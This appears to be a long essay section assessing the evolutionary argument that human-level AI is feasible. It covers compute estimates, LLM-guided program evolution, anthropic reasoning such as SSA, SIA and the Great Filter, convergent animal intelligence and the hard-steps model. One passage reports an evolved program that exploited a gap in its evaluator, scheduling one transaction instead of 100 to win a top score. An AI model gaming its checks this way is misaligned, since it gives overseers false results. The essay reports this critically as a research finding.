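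Energy gives a rough check from another direction. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe an estimate by Ege Erdil, who treated the whole Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. He started from the physical minimum of energy for erasing one bit of information, then made large deductions because living things work far above that minimum and use only a small part of the sunlight. He arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt thought it more realistic to convert energy into computation at the efficiency of a human brain or body, which gave them 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast from 2026, gives her evolution anchor as 10^45, but her report says 10^41.)

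Cotra gave about an 80% chance that one of her lower anchors would be enough, a 10% chance that the evolution anchor was roughly right, and a 10% chance that even more computation would be needed, though she thought 25% was defensible for the last. So she used the evolution anchor mostly as a cautious upper limit. That is reasonable only if 10^41 FLOP would really be enough to rerun evolution.

### Could anyone run it?

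Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, among the largest of any system with a public figure. The largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. A rerun of evolution at 10^41 FLOP would be 2 × 10^14 times as large. Since 5^20 is about 10^14, growth at that pace would reach that size in a little over 20 years. Newer runs may well be larger than Grok 4's, but starting from a run ten times the size would shorten the wait by only about 17 months.

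The growth rate matters more. Astral Codex Ten reports a rate of 3.6 times a year, based on figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, and at that rate the wait is 26 years. Better algorithms also make each operation about three times as effective each year, which would cut the wait to about 14 years. But those algorithmic gains came from training neural networks, and nobody has shown that simulations of evolving animals are improving nearly as fast.

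Two decades of fivefold annual growth is very unlikely. Training runs have grown because companies spent more money, chips got cheaper and the runs lasted longer. Suppose a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs half a billion dollars. Spending the world's entire annual economic output would buy about 200,000 times as much computation. The remaining factor of a billion would have to come from cheaper computing, which would take about 60 years at a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years.

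Power is a harder limit. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules, or nearly a billion years of the world's present electricity supply. Finishing in one year would take about 3 × 10^18 chips, or some 6,000 per square metre of the Earth's surface. Better chips would help a great deal, but if each operation erases 100 bits (the low end of Erdil's assumption), even a conventional computer at the physical limit would use almost 300 years of that electricity supply.

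Adding more chips also can't solve the problem of speed, because generations have to come one after another. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer has to simulate a millisecond of each animal's life in a trillionth of a second. A chip running at 3 gigahertz takes over 300 times that long to complete a single cycle. Even if the run took 1,000 years, the chip would complete only about three cycles per simulated millisecond, which is hardly enough to do anything. A straightforward rerun is therefore not feasible, and the third step of the argument depends on finding a much shorter one.

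### How much could engineers save?

Engineers could surely save some of the computation that evolution used. Evolution doesn't aim for intelligence, it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It can also get stuck on a flawed design, as it did with our retinas. Engineers could make that less likely by giving the candidates they evolve a series of intelligence tests, each slightly harder than the last.

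Testing for fitness could also take much less computation than simulating an animal's whole life. An animal may live for years before its genes prove better or worse than its neighbour's, and much of the result is luck. Cotra points out that engineers could design less noisy tests of exactly the abilities they want. She adds that animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, since their size depended on the available food and space.

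Savings like these multiply. A nematode lives for about a million seconds. If engineers could learn as much from a 100-second test as from its whole life, they would cut the computation by a factor of 10^4. If a billion worms at a time were enough instead of 10^21, they would cut it by another factor of 10^12. Together these would bring Cotra's total down from 10^41 to 10^25 FLOP, fifty times less than Grok 4's training took.

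But nobody knows whether either saving is possible. A smaller population produces fewer mutations in each generation and is more likely to lose good ones by chance, so it might need many more generations. Some abilities, such as learning over months, may not show up in a short test. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, while their argument might require as many as 30. So the third step could be nearly true already, or it could stay false for as long as civilisation lasts.

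Cotra has some evidence that engineers could need far less computation than evolution used. In 2019, DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II at a very high level. Cotra estimates that animal brains together performed that much computation in less than a second. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. The comparison shows that evolution's total is a poor guide to how much computation a particular skill requires. It is weaker evidence about artificial evolution, because AlphaStar learned largely by other methods and began by imitating recorded human games.

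### The cost of a world

All these estimates cover only brains, not the environment around them. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that neurons respond to stimuli, so simulating their activity also requires simulating what the animals saw, touched and ate. He thought Cotra's figure might be too low by many orders of magnitude, but he couldn't say how many.

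The answer depends largely on whether one world can serve all the animals cheaply. Sempere estimated that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Running one such world for the whole of evolution would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which makes no difference to 10^41. But a Minecraft world made for a few players would not do for 10^21 worms. These are some of the possibilities:

| What the simulation includes | Total FLOP, with brains |
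|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 10^41 |
| A world that costs as much as all the brains | 2 × 10^41 |
| A Minecraft world for each worm | 5 × 10^48 |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | 10^60 |

The second row allows for a less detailed environment than it seems to. Cotra's worms would average two million per square metre of the Earth's surface, with 10^4 FLOP/s to simulate the soil, water, smells and bacteria around each one. That might be enough for a very simple world, but not for simulating mud realistically.

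The last row comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose. Ahuja and Schmidt include the estimate in their review, but they think its one operation per atom per second is far too few. With the femtosecond steps that chemists typically use, the total would be 10^75 operations.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that artificial evolution needs anything so realistic. They think the best environment for evolving intelligence would probably be an artificial one, designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. AI programs already develop in simple games and mathematical worlds. Robot bodies would avoid the need for a simulated world, but evolving them in real time might take millions of years.

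A simple simulated world may be enough to evolve intelligence, but assuming so gives up much of what made the evolutionary argument attractive. We know that the real Earth produced intelligence at least once, but we have no such example for a simplified simulation. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the environment, and spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, without getting far. They concluded that if they reduced the world and its population, they would be speculating about what evolution could have taken instead of using what it actually took.

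Accounting for other omissions would raise the figure too. Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, argued that a rerun also needs bodies to connect brains to the world, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Real brains rewire themselves as they grow, and nobody knows how to specify all the designs that evolution could reach. Cotra herself says that for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the neurons. And if intelligence usually takes many planets' worth of trials, one Earth's worth of computation would probably not be enough.

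### What artificial evolution does now

The most successful artificial evolution today doesn't breed brains or animals. It breeds short computer programs, and it uses a large language model to suggest the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is the best-known example. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person writes instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any new version.
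2. The system picks some earlier programs from its database, and the language model proposes changes to them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best ones that work correctly go into the database, along with enough variety to keep the search from settling on one idea too early, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. It can work on programs that span many files, while its predecessor, FunSearch, could evolve only a single function, according to *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026).

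Others have since built open or cheaper versions of AlphaEvolve. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records in fitting circles into a shape, for $28 in total. Its method makes one request to a language model per step and keeps no database of competing programs, so it involves very little evolution. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) notes that some of AlphaEvolve's successors have replaced the evolutionary loop with reinforcement learning.

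These searches are tiny compared with natural evolution. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods unusually thoroughly on five tasks. For each method and task, they ran 40 separate searches of 200 steps each, for a total of 8,000 proposed programs. By comparison, Baum roughly estimated that at least 10^30 creatures have lived on Earth. More steps didn't always help: on one scheduling task, one method got its best results with 60 steps, and the rest of the budget brought no improvement.

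A search can succeed with so few trials because a language model proposes the mutations. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human-written code, so it tends to propose changes that a programmer might try. Shulman and Bostrom thought this sort of clever search might save many orders of magnitude of computation. But the savings depend on a model that machine learning has already made very capable by training it on what people wrote. Such a search might one day help to design human-level AI, but its success would provide very little evidence about what blind variation and selection can do on a computer.

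An evolutionary search also needs an evaluator, and it will exploit any gap in the one it gets. In another of Oved and colleagues' tasks, the programs had to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finished as quickly as possible. The top program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result, but it had scheduled only one transaction, because the evaluator never checked that all 100 were there. To evolve human-level AI this way, engineers would need an automatic test of general intelligence that candidates could pass only by being intelligent, which would be much harder to write than a check for missing transactions.

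## What our own existence shows about how easily intelligence evolves

Both versions of the evolutionary argument require that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The obvious evidence, that it evolved on Earth, would be the same even if it had evolved almost nowhere else, because only planets that produce intelligent beings have anyone on them to notice.

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, illustrates the problem with a fishing net. If fish shorter than six inches slip through your net, a catch of a hundred longer fish can't show whether the pond has any shorter ones. An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind, in which the filter is that somebody has to exist to collect the data.

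Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the other, evolving such intelligence takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it.

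A larger sample wouldn't help. Bostrom imagines that we could ask every intelligent species in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligence evolved on its planet. They would all say yes, and we would have learned nothing about how easily it happens, because we would have asked only where it did. (The number of replies would be informative, if we also knew how many planets there were.)

Other products of evolution don't have this problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. Both evolved on Earth, but that doesn't show that they are about equally difficult to evolve. A civilisation can evolve on a planet where no animal has sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, most civilisations would find none on their planets, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it isn't very hard.

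Our existence does count against the most extreme pessimism. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) estimates that the observable universe probably contains no more than 10^24 planets. If those were the only planets, and intelligence arose on one in 10^1000, the chance of even one civilisation would be at most 1 in 10^976. Odds that low are compatible with our existence only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, which cosmologists can't rule out.

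Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Roger White, think our evidence is that intelligence evolved on *this* planet in particular. That is much more likely if intelligence evolves easily. Bostrom rejects this reading because nobody picked out the Earth in advance and then checked it for intelligent life, and we would have called any planet we evolved on "this planet".

### Two rules and a coin toss

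Philosophers have tried to turn these intuitions into general rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself part of, such as humans or intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

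Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You know how the experiment works, and then you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

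To update your odds by Bayes' rule, you multiply the odds you gave before the discovery by how much more likely the discovery was on one hypothesis than on the other. After heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. After tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. The discovery therefore multiplies the odds of heads by 100 under both rules, but the rules start from different odds.

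| Odds of heads to tails | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| After you learn it is between 1 and 10 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Probability of heads | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, you start with even odds because the coin is fair. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people.

Shulman mentions collective betting as one motive for SIA. Suppose God repeats the experiment many times, and everyone in a low-numbered room is so sure of heads that they stake $50 to win $1. Each toss, heads or tails, puts ten people in those rooms, so as a group they win $10 for every heads and lose $500 for every tails. But a defender of SSA can avoid this result. If the experiment really happens many times, the people from every run belong in one reference class. Half of those in low-numbered rooms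 are there after heads, so SSA also gives heads a probability of 1/2. The rules disagree only about a single toss. The difficulty of evolving intelligence is more like a single toss, because it is one fact about the whole universe.

In another of Shulman's examples, a radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory after heads, or 100 after tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and nobody disputes this. SIA treats existing as similar to getting the call. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because you could have noticed that your phone didn't ring, but you could never have found out that you didn't exist.

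### A billion living planets

Suppose there are a billion planets with life, and you think it equally likely that intelligence arises on one in ten of them or on one in a million. Suppose also that all civilisations have about the same number of people. Under the first hypothesis there would be about 100 million civilisations, and under the second about 1,000.

With SSA and a reference class of intelligent beings, the odds stay at 1 to 1, because on either hypothesis somebody almost certainly exists and everyone in the class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. With SIA, you multiply the odds by the ratio of the number of observers under each hypothesis, which gives 100,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution.

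Two more hypotheses show where SSA starts to respond.

| How often intelligence arises | Expected number of civilisations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 living planet in 10 | 100 million | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

SIA weights each hypothesis by the second column. SSA uses the third, because our existence is evidence against a hypothesis on which there would probably be no observers at all. Our existence therefore favors one in ten over one in a trillion by about 1,000 to 1 under SSA, and by 100 billion to 1 under SIA.

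Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach much the same result as SSA by a different method. They define a reasoner, Alice, by everything she remembers, so each observer has only a tiny probability, ε, of being her. If the universe contains M observers, the probability that Alice exists is about εM, and the probability of then picking her at random from all of them is 1/M. The product is ε for any M of at least 1, so Alice learns from existing only that the universe contains at least one observer. If there are N suitable planets, this is evidence against intelligence evolving on a fraction of them much below 1 in N, but it doesn't favor any higher fraction over another.

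Leaving out the step of picking Alice at random gives a rule that the statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006, which here behaves like SIA. Suppose Alice has spent her whole life in a cell and has no idea how common life is, so she starts by treating every tenfold range of frequencies as equally likely. Under Neal's rule, her existence alone would make her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Brewer and colleagues think this conclusion is far too strong for so little evidence.

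### Who belongs in the reference class?

The result from SSA depends on which observers you include in your reference class. In the coin toss, if that class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 even after you make this discovery. Bostrom argues against classes that leave out observers whose state you can't tell apart from your own, since you might be any of them. But his argument doesn't settle whether to include observers who are clearly different from you.

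The choice of reference class matters a great deal in the planet example. Bostrom points out that if Swedes and Americans are in the same reference class, and you don't know which country has more people, then finding that you are a Swede is some evidence that Sweden does. Similarly, if the class includes all animals, finding that you are a human rather than a beetle is evidence that intelligent beings make up a large share of animals. If planets with life have similar numbers of animals, that share is about 100,000 times larger when intelligence arises on one such planet in ten than when it arises on one in a million. With this class, SSA therefore favors the one-in-ten hypothesis by about 100,000 to 1, as SIA does.

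Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions that matter, provided the class is large enough for the question. They show this convincingly for the populations of countries and expect it to hold for the abundance of life too. But if Alice is a random pick from all animals, their own formula favours frequent intelligence in the same way. They can't easily exclude beetles from the class, because they also say that reference classes need not involve consciousness and could even consist of rocks. The question here is about all planets with life, so by their standard a class limited to intelligent beings may be too small.

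SIA avoids this problem. Shulman and Bostrom explain that a wider reference class gets extra weight for containing more observers, but your own situation makes up a smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

SSA also leads to the doomsday argument, which many people find hard to believe. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human, and the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A randomly chosen human is 1,000 times as likely to be the 60 billionth if the total is 200 billion. If you had given the smaller total a 1% chance, SSA would raise it to about 91% just because of when you were born. SIA cancels this shift, since the larger total has 1,000 times as many people.

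That has attracted several philosophers to SIA. Bostrom, who rejects SIA, thinks the cancellation may be the best thing anyone can say for it.

### Near-certainty from almost no evidence

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, and their evidence favours neither. One theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times as likely. Anyone who applies SIA consistently has to agree with the philosopher.

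The same thing happens with the evolution of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom consider someone whose other evidence makes the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution. Under SIA, that person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution. If biologists discovered that some step towards intelligence was extremely improbable, it would hardly matter. Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument" and says that SIA's defenders have to accept many counterintuitive results.

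SIA also has trouble with infinite universes. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes that universe certain. The fault may lie in how we handle infinity. But in an infinite universe, there are infinitely many civilisations whether intelligence arises on one planet in ten or one in a million, so counting observers no longer distinguishes the two cases. People who use SIA then need another measure. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), for example, counts observers in a given volume of space, which would restore the 100,000 to 1 ratio.

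### The age of the Earth

SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it doesn't simply favour the easiest possible evolution. Part of our evidence is that we appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, more planets would have it, but it would have taken this long on few of them.

As a simple model of the effect, suppose that intelligence requires one lucky event, equally likely in any year, and that a billion planets with life stay habitable long enough. The table shows how many of these planets first develop intelligence at about the same age as Earth did, within a million-year window.

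| Average wait for intelligence | Planets that match ours |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | 0 |
| 1 billion years | 11,000 |
| 4.5 billion years | 82,000 |
| 45 billion years | 20,000 |
| 45 trillion years | 22 |

SIA most favours an average wait for intelligence to evolve that matches our own history. A wait ten times longer is still a quarter as likely, even though intelligence would then appear on only about one in nine planets that stay habitable for 5.5 billion years. SIA is therefore much better at ruling out extremely hard evolution than at distinguishing easy from fairly hard evolution. Our history probably involved more than one lucky step, which complicates the calculation.

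### The silent sky

We also see no sign of other intelligent life. As *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, and any species able to travel between the stars has had plenty of time to colonise the Earth. The economist Robin Hanson called whatever stops life from spreading across the galaxy the "Great Filter". It might come early, if life or intelligence hardly ever evolves, or late, if travel between stars is practically impossible or civilisations destroy themselves first.

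SIA strongly favours a late filter, because a late filter allows many more civilisations to reach our stage. If you are 99.9% sure that intelligence arises on one living planet in a million, and give a 0.1% chance to its arising on one in ten with something stopping every civilisation from spreading, your initial odds are 999 to 1 against common intelligence. But common intelligence would produce 100,000 times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA raises its odds by that factor, to about 100 to 1 in favour.

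Without SIA, an early filter is a good explanation for why we see no other civilizations. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites Sandberg and colleagues (2018), who suggested that estimates of how often life begins could reasonably span more than 200 orders of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, we may well be alone, and an empty sky isn't very surprising.

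Another possibility is that expanding civilisations are rare but have already filled most of the universe, and we evolved in a part they haven't reached. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) calls this assumption "strong, contrived and unfounded". The paper also distinguishes technological civilisations from life in general. The absence of visible alien civilisations is compatible with a universe full of microbes, so even a very strong early filter might lie between microbes and people.

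A late filter supports the premise that intelligence evolves easily, but it may weaken the conclusion that human-level AI is within reach. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied three rules, including SSA and SIA, and found that they generally imply a greater risk of human extinction than previously thought, although SSA gives different results under some assumptions. Shulman and Bostrom also report her argument that advanced AI would probably be better than humans at crossing space, so if something nearly always prevents expansion, that is a reason to doubt that civilisations build AI powerful enough to do it. Anyone who relies on SIA to show that human-level AI is within reach has to account for this evidence too. It doesn't rule out human-level AI, since a machine could be as intelligent as a person and still be unable to cross the galaxy.

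### If we might be in a simulation

In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom suggested that advanced civilisations might run enormous numbers of computer simulations of people like us. If simulated people can be conscious, they could vastly outnumber people who evolved. SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, so it can favour the hypothesis that we are simulated even if you first thought it very unlikely. If you start by giving that hypothesis one chance in a million, and it implies a trillion times as many people with your experiences, you end up a million to one in favour of it.

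This changes what SIA implies about evolution. The number of simulated people depends mainly on how much computing power civilisations can build, and a few civilisations might be enough to use most of the available matter and energy. In the planet example, if 1,000 civilisations could use as much of these resources as 100 million could, there would be about the same number of people like us under both hypotheses, so the 100,000 to 1 preference for one in ten would almost disappear. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the resources for creating observers go unused. SIA would still reject a rate of one in 10^1000.

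The simulation argument also weakens the case for a late filter, since some civilisation must survive long enough to build the simulations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of us. Shulman and Bostrom argue that SIA combined with the simulation hypothesis also directly favours the feasibility of AI, because advanced AI would make very large simulated populations easier to create.

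But even if somebody has simulated us, we won't necessarily build human-level AI before long. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested in the 2012 symposium that our creators would probably destroy us before we built anything intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that they might well run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards, in which case no one would be watching most simulated civilisations. Neither has evidence about what such creators would do.

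### What to do without an agreed rule

Chalmers said he was "fairly sympathetic" to SIA and accepted that it raises the probability that intelligence evolves easily, but he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, which seems sensible. Our existence is overwhelming evidence against intelligence being extremely hard to evolve if SIA is right and we set simulations aside, but it shows almost nothing if SSA with a reference class of intelligent beings is right. Nobody has a rule that avoids all the objections, and it would be rash to let such a disputed principle outweigh whatever biologists find.

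Both rules do allow us to learn from traits that weren't necessary for intelligent beings to evolve. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Since bats have it, Shulman and Bostrom calculate that you should now think the 100% figure is 100 times as likely as the 1% figure. Selection effects don't bias this inference, because we would exist even if bats had never evolved echolocation. Intelligence in species that aren't our ancestors can provide the same kind of evidence.

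## Evidence from other intelligent animals and from evolutionary timing

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and its descendants also include earthworms. As with bat sonar, we would still exist if octopuses had never become intelligent, so the selection effect doesn't explain why they did.

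Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Shulman and Bostrom rely on it because it is informative even under SSA with a reference class of intelligent beings, where our own existence shows almost nothing. If complex learning took extraordinary luck to evolve, we should expect to find it only among our own ancestors.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

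The dates and most of the abilities in this table come from Shulman and Bostrom's review of the evidence.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | What the animals can do |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Remember, signal visually, use tools |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Make tools, pass on ways of using them, deceive rivals to protect hidden food |
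| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Use tools, judge numbers, show signs of empathy, recognise themselves in a mirror |

In the best-known experiment with a bird, a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without being trained to, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species often bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been adapting a habit rather than inventing a solution. The evidence from mirror tests on elephants is also limited. In a 2006 experiment, researchers painted a mark on the heads of three elephants where they could see it only in a mirror, and one of the three touched it repeatedly. The case for elephant intelligence rests on many kinds of behaviour taken together, and Shulman and Bostrom cite one review that rates elephants as comparable to non-human great apes.

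Octopuses are the most useful of the three for this argument because the ancestor we share with them was simple. They have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and nearly all of it must have evolved separately from ours. Divers have filmed octopuses carrying halves of coconut shells across the seabed and later putting them together as a shelter.

The ancestor we share with crows already had a proper brain, so crows and humans might have inherited some of the same circuits. *Science* published two studies of this question in February 2025. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared the development of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar jobs in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the embryo's brain, which suggests that the two groups evolved these circuits separately. Bastienne Zaremba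 and colleagues found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, but that many of the excitatory types have diverged. So birds and mammals seem to have inherited some of the same types of neuron but evolved the more advanced circuits independently.

How much should this raise anyone's confidence that intelligence evolves easily? Suppose you think there may have been one great barrier on the way to human intelligence, and you give each of these possibilities a 25% chance:

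- The barrier came before or at the first nervous systems.
- It came between those and the intelligence of a crow.
- It came between a crow's intelligence and a human's.
- There was no barrier.

The intelligence of octopuses and crows nearly rules out the second possibility, so the other three rise to about 33% each. The chance that the barrier lies in the evolution of brains after the first nervous systems falls from 50% to about 33%, which is good news for engineers. But the chance that it lies between crows and people rises from 25% to about 33%.

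### What the animals leave open

Convergence is not evidence about traits that the lineages inherited from their common ancestor. Eyes evolved separately in many groups of animals, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor's neurons might have made large, capable brains possible later, and evolving that feature might have taken enormous luck. Nervous systems probably evolved only once, although some biologists think comb jellies evolved theirs separately.

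Another worry is that an octopus's intelligence may be of a kind that can't develop much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with a chess program, which can beat any human but is no use as a starting point for a machine that can do everything else. If the brains of octopuses and crows are dead ends of this sort, we can learn little about human-level intelligence from the fact that they evolved easily.

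No species outside our own branch of the apes has ever reached human-level intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr noted that of perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one evolved such intelligence. Carl Sagan replied that many paths to intelligence, each unlikely, can together make it likely. Another answer is that the first species to reach this level may prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions, are now the dominant tool-users everywhere, and may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction.

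The lack of a second human-level species is very weak evidence that the last stage was hard. If another species had built a civilisation 50 million years ago, we would probably not be here, so we were bound to find ourselves the first. There has been almost no time for a second since then, because a few hundred thousand years is very short on the timescale of evolution. This removes an objection, but convergence still provides no positive evidence that a crow's descendants could easily become as intelligent as people.

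### Carter's argument from our late arrival

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used a different kind of evidence, the timing of humans' appearance on Earth. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. Humans therefore arrived about four-fifths of the way through the time available.

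Carter considered three possibilities. Intelligence might typically take much less time to evolve than a planet stays habitable, about the same time, or much longer. He thought the second unlikely, because it would be a coincidence for the pace of evolution to match the lifetime of a star. If the first were true, we should have appeared much earlier. That leaves the third, on which most planets with life never produce intelligence. The few that do must produce it before they become uninhabitable, so their inhabitants will find, as we do, that intelligence took nearly as long to evolve as their planet stays habitable.

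The table illustrates the argument using the earlier model, in which intelligence requires a single lucky event. It assumes that planets stay habitable for 5.6 billion years and shows what share of all civilisations would arise at least as late as ours.

| Average wait for the event | Civilisations that arise as late as ours |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | Practically none |
| 1 billion years | 0.7% |
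| 10 billion years | 15% |
| 1 trillion years | 20% |

Our late arrival is strong evidence that intelligence does not evolve very easily. But the probability of arriving this late, given that we evolved at all, hardly changes once the average wait exceeds ten billion years, and it would still be 20% if the average wait were a trillion trillion years. So we can't tell from the date whether intelligence was fairly unlikely to evolve or almost impossible.

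The argument assumes that the timescales of biology and the Sun are independent, and that independent timescales usually differ greatly. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tested the second assumption on sets of unrelated numbers. For example, only 1.3% of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives were between a tenth of a year and ten years, and the average for three such comparisons was 2.6%. This supports Carter only if the time needed to evolve intelligence could have been almost anything, as half-lives can. If we already knew that it had to be between, say, a billion and a hundred billion years, the match would not be surprising.

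### Hanson's locks

To explain the third possibility, Carter proposed that our ancestors had passed one or more hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. The two he originally suggested were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

Robin Hanson illustrated the mathematics in 1998 with a person who has to open five locks in a row by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Suppose that everyone who tries has just one hour, and that you hear only about those who succeed. In a typical success, the two easiest locks still take very little time, but the other three each take about a quarter of an hour, so you can't tell from the times which of the three is hardest. Anyone who needed ten hours for the fourth lock failed, so you never hear about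 them. Even if one of the locks took a million years on average, in the successful runs it would take about as long as the other hard locks.

The same thing follows from a formula. If a step has a small chance λ of happening in any billion years, then the chance that it happens within *t* billion years is about λ*t*. For *n* steps that have to happen in a fixed order, the chance that they have all happened by time *t* is roughly

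λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

The formula divides by *n*! (the number of possible orders) because the steps must happen in one particular order. The chance of success grows as *t*ⁿ, so with three hard steps, it is eight times as high on a planet that stays habitable twice as long.

Among the planets that complete all *n* steps before some deadline *T*, the share that had finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. The λs cancel, so this share does not depend on how hard the steps were.

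For the Earth, *t* is 4.5 billion years and *T* is 5.6 billion, if 1.1 billion are left. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)⁷, or a little over 21%, of successful planets like ours would have produced intelligence as early as the Earth did, so the Earth's timing is not very surprising. The share falls to 7% with 12 steps, about 1% with 20, and less than one in a billion with 100. With 100 steps, most successful planets would have produced intelligence only just before the deadline.

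The formula also implies that the average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1). Four steps would leave 1.1 billion years, which is what we seem to have. Carter at first expected only one or two hard steps because he assumed the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun lasted, about ten billion years. He revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), after climate models had shortened the estimate of the time remaining.

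This limit on the number of steps helps the evolutionary argument by weakening the objection that our ancestors were lucky at every stage, so that the whole history of brains gives a false impression of how fast evolution works. A long run of lucky steps would have used up nearly all the time available. If the model is right, the luck was concentrated in a few steps, and the others happened through ordinary evolution.

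However, the limit depends on the estimate of the time left. Shulman and Bostrom call a billion years an upper bound, because some other disaster might have made the Earth unsuitable for large animals sooner. If only 300 million years were left, 24 hard steps would fit our history as well as seven do with a billion. The model also assumes that a step is permanent once life has passed it, although an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that made it. And it would miss some dead ends. Suppose that nervous systems evolve easily, but nearly all of them are of a type that can't develop into a human brain, and whichever type comes first shuts out the rest. Hardly any planets would then produce intelligence, but the timing of evolution on those that did would look normal.

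### How rare does the timing make us?

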